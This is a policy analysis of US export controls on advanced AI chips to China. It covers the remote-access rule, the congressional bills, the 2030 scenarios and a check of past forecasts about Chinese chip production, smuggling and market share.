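A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia never imports them, so the older controls on shipments did not clearly apply. BIS (2026) announced a rule in mid-November to stop companies from avoiding the controls this way. The Treasury and the National Security Council, not BIS, wrote the rule.

The rule still restricts the supply of chips. According to Morrison Foerster, a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Computing power is significant if its total processing performance exceeds 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H100s.

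Suppose an operator in Japan wants to rent 500 H100s to a Chinese developer. Their combined performance is 7.9 million, under the threshold. If the operator has a second site that shares work with the first and rents another 400 to Chinese customers there, the total is 14.2 million and the supplier needs a licence. The rule also covers later changes, so an operator that bought its chips for Japanese customers cannot simply switch them to Chinese customers above the threshold.

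Suppliers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt. ITIF objects to controls partly because American companies lose business to foreign competitors, but this exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in those markets.

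Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". So the rule had probably cut off little computing power by early December.

Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is the most specific evidence that withholding compute would slow a Chinese developer, but it is a forecast about one company and a complete cut-off. The rule may not cause a complete cut-off, because BIS can grant licences and smaller amounts of rented computing don't need one.

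The rule has another gap. Anyone can download an open model such as K3 and run it on American chips. A Malaysian company that runs a Chinese model for Malaysian customers isn't providing computing power to a Chinese company, so the rule apparently wouldn't apply to it. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread.

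### Causes that arrive together

If Moonshot's next model is late, the remote-access rule will be only one possible reason. American developers and officials were also cracking down on distillation, and both measures would slow Moonshot at the same time. An ordinary technical failure could also delay the model.

The earlier episodes have the same weakness, because no one can observe what would have happened if China had kept buying H20s without interruption. Beijing and Washington were changing their policies at the same time, each acting partly on what it expected the other to do next. Chinese developers also still had American chips, through smuggling and overseas rental, when Washington was supposedly withholding them.

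It would be more useful to compare Chinese developers that rent many chips abroad with those that depend mostly on chips in China. If release intervals lengthen after February 2027 mainly for the first group, the rule is a likely cause, because a general slowdown or a crackdown on distillation should affect both. The comparison would still be imperfect, since developers that rent abroad may differ in other ways, and those that lose access may compete with the second group for chips in China.

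### Castro and the AEI scholars on the Nvidia affair

The allegations about Megaspeed became a crisis for Nvidia in November 2026. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November and returned 11 days later, according to Mueller. Castro published his response on the day of the resignation. Scissors and Wong published theirs on 23 November, a week after BIS issued the remote-access rule.

Castro favours targeted enforcement against companies that break the rules. He fears that Congress will respond to an alleged Chinese espionage operation with broad restrictions that hurt American chipmakers. Beijing wants Chinese companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips, so he thinks a law that prevents Nvidia from selling to them would help Beijing achieve that goal.

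Scissors and Wong think the affair gives Congress a chance to close the loopholes they accuse Washington of protecting. The delay over Megaspeed gives Scissors another reason to distrust executive action, since officials already had the power to list the company but did not use it until late November.

Both want better enforcement, and Scissors has long complained that it is weak. When Bessent raised the possibility of selling Nvidia's top chips to China, Scissors told the Washington Examiner that technology transfer was the larger problem, saying "We're not protecting the tech" (*China hawks urge caution as Bessent floats sales of top Nvidia chips*). They disagree about whether Congress should go beyond punishing violators and restrict transactions that are now legal.

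Three bills bring out the difference.

**The Remote Access Security Act**, which the House has passed, would extend export controls to restricted technology used through cloud services. Castro considers the concern legitimate but thinks a broad law could create uncertainty for lawful cloud businesses and raise their costs. For someone who shares Scissors and Wong's concern, rented computing is an obvious loophole. The November rule already restricts much of the same activity, but a future administration could withdraw it as easily as this one dropped the diffusion rule. The bill would also strengthen the government's legal position, because Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about earlier data-centre arrangements contestable.

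**The AI OVERWATCH Act** would give Congress advance notice of certain chip sales to China and other countries of concern, and a chance to block them by joint resolution. The December 2025 draft covered chips at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). The version that a House committee approved a month later would also ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). Castro objects that the review would expose even sales that meet every existing requirement to political uncertainty. That uncertainty is one reason the review appeals to those who, like Fedasiuk, do not want a president to trade chips away at a summit. But the review would constrain a president less than the Blackwell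 ban would, because he can veto a joint resolution, and Congress would then usually need two-thirds of both houses to stop a sale he favoured.

**The Chip Security Act** would require advanced chips to have security mechanisms that let the government check whether buyers had diverted them. Castro lists it among proposals that go further than the remote-access bill, but it resembles the targeted enforcement he recommends because it would help find diverted chips without restricting lawful sales. CNAS also recommended location checks and noted that Nvidia had reportedly developed technology that begins to make them possible. Scissors wants painful penalties, which require finding violators, and location checks would make that easier. The checks would not show who was using a chip over the internet if the chip was where it was supposed to be.

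Beijing's refusals weaken Castro's case against the AI OVERWATCH Act for the moment. A law that blocked H200 sales would cost Nvidia little while China was admitting so few of the chips, and it would give Huawei few new customers. The refusals also make the law less valuable to supporters of denial. Restricting remote access would have more effect, because Chinese developers are renting the chips and American suppliers are earning money from the data centres. Castro's warning about lost revenue is most likely to apply there, as is the AEI scholars' hope of slowing China.

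On 3 December, AEI's commentary *The Biggest Casualty of the Nvidia Scandal Is China* (2026) asked whether Huang's support for China's AI ambitions would return with him. Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee the same day. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that Trump might have to bargain with Congress over restrictions.

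### Two scenarios for 2030

Rhodium Group modelled two scenarios in December 2026. In the first, Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent computing power from large American cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. The figures below are the projected ratios of computing power installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese companies.

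| | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals and managed access | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement gives the United States the larger lead in every column. Its benefit by 2030 depends heavily on how well Chinese factories do. Enforcement raises the lead from 5 times to 17 times if they do badly, but only from 3 times to 5 times if they do well.

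Those comparisons assume that American policy doesn't affect the growth of Chinese production, which ITIF disputes. If ITIF is entirely right, access to American computing keeps Chinese production slow and strict enforcement makes it fast. The United States would then have five times China's computing power in 2030 under either policy, and enforcement would have cost American companies revenue for no lasting gain. If Scissors is right that Beijing will build its industry at about the same pace whatever Washington does, enforcement leaves the United States further ahead whether that pace is slow or fast. The episodes since April 2025 give some support to Scissors's view, since Beijing kept favouring domestic chips after Washington reopened sales. They cannot show how much faster Chinese companies moved because Washington had stopped sales earlier.

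Even in the case most favourable to ITIF, enforcement produces a much wider lead in 2027. Rhodium Group explains that people disagree about the value of that lead because they expect AI to progress at different speeds. Some expect AI systems that can build their own successors to give the leading country a decisive advantage soon, which would make a few years matter enormously. Huang and others expect more gradual progress, which would make the longer contest over chip production and revenue more important.

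Managed access also differs from selling chips because an American cloud company can cut off a customer that rents from it, while Nvidia cannot take back an H200 it has sold. Dependence on rented computing would give Washington more leverage, at least until Chinese companies had an alternative. But this leverage exists only if renting from approved companies is the main way to get American computing power, so Rhodium Group treats closing the smuggling routes and unregulated rentals as a precondition for either policy.

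Rhodium Group thinks a muddle between the two scenarios is most likely, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will keep Washington from committing to either. The United States would give up some revenue from China without fully cutting off its access, while Beijing continued to build its own industry.

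## Dated predictions about Chinese chips compared with the record

In Rhodium Group's scenarios, the value of strict enforcement depends heavily on how fast Chinese chip production grows. ITIF and the AEI scholars have made predictions about that growth since 2023, and there is now enough evidence to check some of them. Chinese companies supply about half of the AI chips shipped in China, which fits ITIF's expectations, but they cannot meet demand. Miller correctly predicted that Chinese factories would stay far behind, but he was wrong about smuggling. It is harder to establish how much the controls contributed to China's progress.

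### Shipments in the first half of 2026

Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips for data centres in China between January and June 2026, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7 percent of the market, Cambricon 5, Kunlunxin 4 and Hygon 3.

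Together with Huawei, these companies had 47 percent of a market of about 2 million chips. IDC tracks six more Chinese suppliers, so the total Chinese share was probably around half. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, put it above half in July.

Nvidia's 34 percent is a share of chips, not of computing power. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) reports that IDC did not specify which products made up that share, or whether they included Nvidia's best chips, the B200 and B300. Nvidia supplied far more than 34 percent of the computing power if many of the chips were B200s, but it may have supplied less if most were cut-down chips like the H20.

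Nvidia's total is surprisingly high, given that its own accounts show hardly any H200 sales in China. Jensen Huang has put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026). IDC may have counted chips that reached China through resellers, which Nvidia would not count as its own sales there. Huawei's Eric Xu claims Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, though Huawei concedes Nvidia's share is hard to measure, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

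Huawei expects about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up 60 percent from $7.5 billion in 2025. That would still be only about a tenth of what Nvidia earned in the quarter to October.

### Where the dies came from

Huawei had a large stock of dies from TSMC, so its shipments don't measure how much Chinese factories can make. SemiAnalysis's estimates imply that about 900,000 of these dies were left at the end of 2025, enough for 450,000 chips with two dies each. Most of the chips Huawei shipped in early 2026 could therefore still have contained TSMC dies. CSIS's lower estimate of the original stock implies that the stock was nearly gone by January and that SMIC made almost all the dies Huawei used after that.

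SemiAnalysis expected the stock to run out within nine months of its September 2025 report, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Shipments in the second half of 2026 should therefore be better evidence of what China can manufacture. Huawei is also building its own factories, which SemiAnalysis thought could match or exceed SMIC's capacity in 2026.

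In May 2025, ITIF cited reports that SMIC was close to a 5-nanometre process. SMIC's newest process, N+3, is used in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. Shilov (2026), in *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*, reports that N+3, which doesn't use EUV, packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6, an improved 7-nanometre process. But N+3 cannot match modern processes in speed or energy efficiency. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, also places it in the 7-nanometre class.

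Inefficient chips use more electricity for the same work. This matters less in China than it would in the United States, because China has spare electricity.

The Kirin 9030 is weak evidence about the yield of AI chips, whose dies are several times larger.

### Shortages of capacity and memory

SMIC used 93.7 percent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and told customers to expect higher prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Fifteen Chinese chip designers were competing for its 7-nanometre production, which Liang and Li consider a more immediate constraint than China's ability to design chips (2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*).

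This conflicts with what Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025, that SMIC would have plenty of spare capacity. They thought even large-scale Ascend production would need at most 20,000 wafers a month, while SMIC's capacity would rise from 60,000 in 2026 to 80,000 in 2027. Either SMIC has less advanced capacity than they estimated, or other customers and poor yields have used up more of it.

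They also expected Chinese memory to support only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends in all of 2026. Huawei shipped about twice that many in six months. It must have used other memory, such as stockpiled or smuggled HBM and the slower memory in the Ascend 950PR, or sold chips it had finished earlier. The Straits Times reports that Huawei has also begun to develop its own memory. Epoch AI still considers HBM the tightest limit on Huawei's production. It estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output of computing power could remain around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

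According to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026), Huawei acknowledged in September that it could not keep up with demand. Moonshot had turned away new subscribers two months earlier because it lacked computing power. Analysts cited in ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) said Chinese companies still often relied on American chips to train their models.

### The forecasts and their outcomes

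The verdicts below concern only whether the predicted event happened. For forecasts about the effects of controls, the question of cause comes later.

| Author and date | Claim | Outcome by early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ezell and colleagues at ITIF, 2019 | If controls cut exports of emerging technologies by 5 to 20 percent, US firms would lose $14.1 billion to $56.3 billion over five years | ITIF assumed the cuts and did not predict them | Never tested |
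| ITIF, October 2023 | Controls would make China self-sufficient in many kinds of chip sooner | Chinese companies have about half the home market for AI chips but still depend on foreign tools and memory | Partly held |
| ITIF, October 2023 | Yields at Chinese factories would improve with experience | SMIC has a denser process, but its yields remain uncertain | Too early |
| ITIF, October 2023 | China would retaliate more aggressively | China held back rare-earth magnets in 2025, in a dispute that also involved tariffs | Partly held |
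| ITIF, October 2023 | Losing China could start a "death spiral" of falling sales and research | American chipmakers' sales and research grew | Failed so far |
| Scissors, May 2024 | Beijing would replace foreign chip companies whatever Washington did | Beijing discouraged purchases of H20s and H200s after Washington allowed them | Held so far |
| Scissors, May 2024 | New American investment in Chinese chipmaking could fall to zero by 2027 | The date has not arrived | Too early |
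| ITIF, January 2025 | Many countries would choose China if forced to pick a side | The diffusion rule never applied | Never tested |
| ITIF, May 2025 | Chinese companies would replace American suppliers | Huawei's shipments nearly doubled but replaced only part of Nvidia's | Partly held |
| ITIF, May 2025, citing analysts | New Ascend chips would match the H100 at 60 to 70 percent of the cost | The 910C performed about 60 percent as well as the H100 for DeepSeek | Failed on performance |
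| Miller, December 2025 | China's capacity for advanced chips would be under 5 percent of the West's in 2026 and 2027 | Probably under 5 percent in 2026 | Held so far; too early for 2027 |
| Miller, December 2025 | China would have access to only 5 percent of the world's AI compute | About 14 percent, including smuggled and rented chips | Failed |
| Miller, December 2025 | Smuggling was too small to affect the strategic balance | Smuggled chips may be a third of China's compute | Failed |
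| Fedasiuk and Torres for AEI, April 2026 | China's DUV machines could print Huawei's target of 1.6 million dies in 2026 | Huawei's shipments are on course to exceed the target, but many dies may be from TSMC | Partly held |

### Did Chinese companies fill Nvidia's gap?

IDC's figures imply that Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips in China in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Huawei shipped at most 270,000 more, replacing at most about half of them by number. Other Chinese companies replaced some of the rest, since nine of the eleven that IDC tracks increased their shipments. The gap looks much larger measured against what Nvidia might have sold. Huang has put the Chinese market at $50 billion a year, and Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for 2026 is about a quarter of that.

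ITIF was right that Chinese companies would have a stronger incentive and a larger opportunity to replace American suppliers. But it gave no quantity or date, so almost any growth in Chinese sales would have fitted its forecast. Miller predicted a share below 5 percent in two named years, a forecast that more outcomes could contradict.

ITIF's specific claim about performance was its least accurate. It reported that analysts expected Huawei's next Ascend chips to perform "on par with the Nvidia H100". The 910C performed poorly at DeepSeek, and when Feith testified in June 2026, Huawei's newer 950PR still lagged behind the H100, a chip from 2022.

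In the same commentary, ITIF judged that China was probably still a few years behind American chipmakers. That judgment has held up well, since Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030. ITIF's 2024 warning that progress would be very difficult for China, especially under export controls, has also held up well. These more cautious judgments fit the record better than ITIF's claim that the government was hastening China's ascent "rather than slowing" it.

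### Miller's 5 percent

Miller's written testimony refers to capacity for "sub-7nm" chips, but he probably meant chips at 7 nanometres and below, since he was summarising IFP's estimates of all Chinese AI chip production. Read literally, his forecast was almost certain to be right, because even SMIC's newest process belongs to the 7-nanometre class.

IDC's figures allow a rough check of that broader claim. If Huawei ships as many chips in the second half of 2026 as in the first, it will ship about 1.14 million that year. IFP's conversion of Huawei's 2025 shipments implies that one B300 equals about 5.5 Ascends, and on paper one B300 equals nearly seven of the newer Ascend 950s. Huawei's 2026 shipments would therefore equal 165,000 to 210,000 B300s, or 2.4 to 3 percent of the 6.89 million that IFP expects the United States to produce.

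T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon together shipped about two-thirds as many chips as Huawei. If their chips were as powerful as Huawei's, the five companies would reach 4 to 5 percent. The true figure is probably lower, because Miller's claim concerns what Chinese factories can make, so dies from TSMC would not count. Still, Huawei's shipments alone would exceed the top of IFP's range, 160,000 B300-equivalents, so Miller's forecast has less room for error than the estimates behind it suggested.

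Miller also told senators that China had "access to only 5% of the world's AI compute". Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, but that figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates a total equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. That is 14 percent of the world total of 20 million, which ChinaTalk takes from Epoch AI, with a range of 9 to 24 percent.

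Miller told the senators that Chinese companies were training models in foreign data centres because they could not get enough chips at home, which is good evidence of a shortage in China.

### Miller on smuggling

Miller's view of smuggling already looked doubtful when he testified. Six months earlier, CNAS (2025) had estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips made up 10 percent of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, and they could have made up as much as 40 percent. CNAS extrapolated from known cases and warned that its range showed possible outcomes, so Miller had reason to be cautious about the number.

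In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* estimated that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. The low end is close to the total of nearly 300,000 that Epoch AI compiled from indictments and investigative reporting. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. Most of the smuggled chips would have been in China before Miller testified.

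Trade records also suggest smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, about six times the $0.6 billion of exports that Malaysia recorded. Countries' trade figures often differ for reasons other than smuggling, but a gap this large is rare.

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s legally or from its own factories. Another 660,000 from smuggling would increase that total by more than half. An American lead of 15 to 1, for example, would shrink to less than 10 to 1. The United States would still be far ahead, so Miller's broader forecast of a "dramatic lead" still holds, but smuggling would have added more to China's computing power than many of the legal sales that Washington debated.

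Miller also thought China's ban on foreign chips in some of its data centres might weaken the incentive to smuggle. The December 2026 estimate of about a million restricted chips in China gives little sign that it has. Private developers can still use American chips, and Chinese suppliers cannot offer them enough alternatives.

### What the DUV forecast predicted

Fedasiuk and Torres wrote that China's DUV machines would "almost certainly be capable" of printing 1.6 million dies in 2026. Huawei's shipments are consistent with this prediction. The 572,000 chips it shipped by June contained about 1.1 million dies, at two per chip, and a similar second half would bring the total to 2.3 million.

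But the forecast concerned what the machines could print, and shipments cannot confirm it while some of the dies may have come from TSMC. A shortfall would not have disproved it either, since Huawei could have run out of memory first. Teardowns of chips made in late 2026 would be a better test because they can identify the factory that made each die. The calculation from the number of machines already makes the forecast plausible, and Chinese designers' competition for SMIC's capacity suggests that lithography did not limit output in 2026.

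### How much the controls added

China's central government set up a chip fund of 139 billion yuan in 2014, eight years before the first American controls on AI chips. It added one of 204 billion in 2019 and one of 344 billion in 2024, according to ITIF. The second fund was 47 percent larger than the first, and the third was 69 percent larger than the second, so spending grew faster after 2022, but not dramatically. It is also hard to classify the 2019 fund as coming before or after American restrictions, because Washington put Huawei on the Entity List that year. The funds cover only part of what Chinese governments spend on chips.

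Nvidia's market share is better evidence for ITIF. Huang said Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). He has an interest in blaming the controls, but if his figure is roughly right, eight years of state spending from 2014 had barely reduced Nvidia's share of the AI chip market. Less than four years after the first controls, that share had fallen to 34 percent.

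Part of that fall would occur even without any improvement in Chinese chipmaking, because if Washington stops Nvidia from selling chips, Huawei's share rises even if Huawei makes no more than before. ITIF claims that controls made China better at producing chips, which has to be judged by how many chips China produces and how good they are, not by market share.

Controls on American chips can raise Chinese output only if Chinese factories have spare capacity, or if higher sales pay for more. There was little spare capacity in 2026. Fifteen designers were competing for SMIC's 7-nanometre wafers, so customers driven away from Nvidia mostly added to the wait for chips rather than to output. The extra demand raised prices, and SMIC's profit nearly tripled in the second quarter from a year earlier. James says American sanctions have given the company a captive market for AI chips.

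Profits like these could finance new factories over several years, which is how ITIF's argument would work. But controls on tools limit how quickly SMIC can turn the money into capacity. The outcome ITIF fears is therefore most realistic in the late 2020s, and only if China can still buy DUV machines or learn to make them.

The controls have probably already helped Huawei most in software, because it gains experience from developers who would otherwise use Nvidia's chips, and state subsidies cannot easily buy that experience. Huawei has now received large orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware, and American restrictions gave those companies a reason to place them.

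CSIS described in 2026 how Beijing held back imports of the H200. This can be read as evidence that American controls were not the only cause of China's shift to domestic chips, because offering the H200 should otherwise have slowed it. Supporters of ITIF can reply that the offer came too late. ABC News reports that Beijing had already switched to encouraging domestic chips by the time Trump agreed to H200 sales.

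One partial test of Scissors's view is whether Chinese customers are also replacing foreign chips that the AI chip controls largely leave alone. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that Chinese customers supplied 90.8 percent of it. Demand was unexpectedly strong for power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers. These go into AI systems, but they are mostly ordinary chips that foreign companies can still sell in China. Chinese customers seem to be buying local chips even where Washington has not forced them to, which supports Scissors's view. However, they may also fear future restrictions, and the worldwide AI boom has increased demand for every supplier.

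Ma's article in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, cites industry observers who say China's switch to domestic chips is irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. Chinese state media have a reason to portray American policy as futile. But if the observers are right, relaxing controls would win back few customers for Nvidia, which would weaken ITIF's case. Tightening them would also do little to speed up China's efforts further, which would support the AEI scholars' case.

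The evidence best fits a middle position, in which Beijing would have pursued its own AI chips without any controls, but Chinese companies would have adopted them more slowly and put less effort into their software. The controls probably have not increased the total computing power available in China so far, because Huawei's extra chips replaced only part of the lost Nvidia supply, while limits on tools and memory held back Huawei's output. No one has measured these effects separately, and Schumacher's caution in his CSIS study of American chipmakers applies here too.

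### Far behind and advancing quickly

China can be far behind and still be advancing faster than expected, as CFR's forecast of Huawei's production illustrates. Arguments about its progress often set evidence of one against evidence of the other.

CFR assumed that Huawei would produce 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimates it knew of, and called this assumption very aggressive. Fedasiuk and Torres later put Huawei's reported shipments for that year at 800,000. Huawei has also moved up the training version of its Ascend 960 by three quarters, according to Peddie. But it is unlikely to reach the 2 million chips that CFR assumed for 2026, since steady shipments in the second half would bring the year's total to only about 1.14 million.

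CFR's main conclusion still holds. Under its aggressive assumptions, Huawei would make 4 million chips in 2027, five times as many as in 2025. But Huawei's total computing power would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent, because Nvidia's chips were improving faster and its production was also growing.

A constant delay can also hide rapid progress. If Nvidia's best chip doubles in power every two years and Huawei stays four years behind, Huawei's best chip also doubles every two years but always has a quarter of the power of Nvidia's. An analyst who only compares the two companies would miss that Huawei's performance quadruples every four years.

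Which of these matters more depends on what China wants the chips for. In a race to train the best model, Chinese developers have to keep up with American ones, so the ratio matters most. A military system or a government data centre may need only a certain amount of computing power, and Huawei can eventually supply that even if Nvidia stays far ahead.
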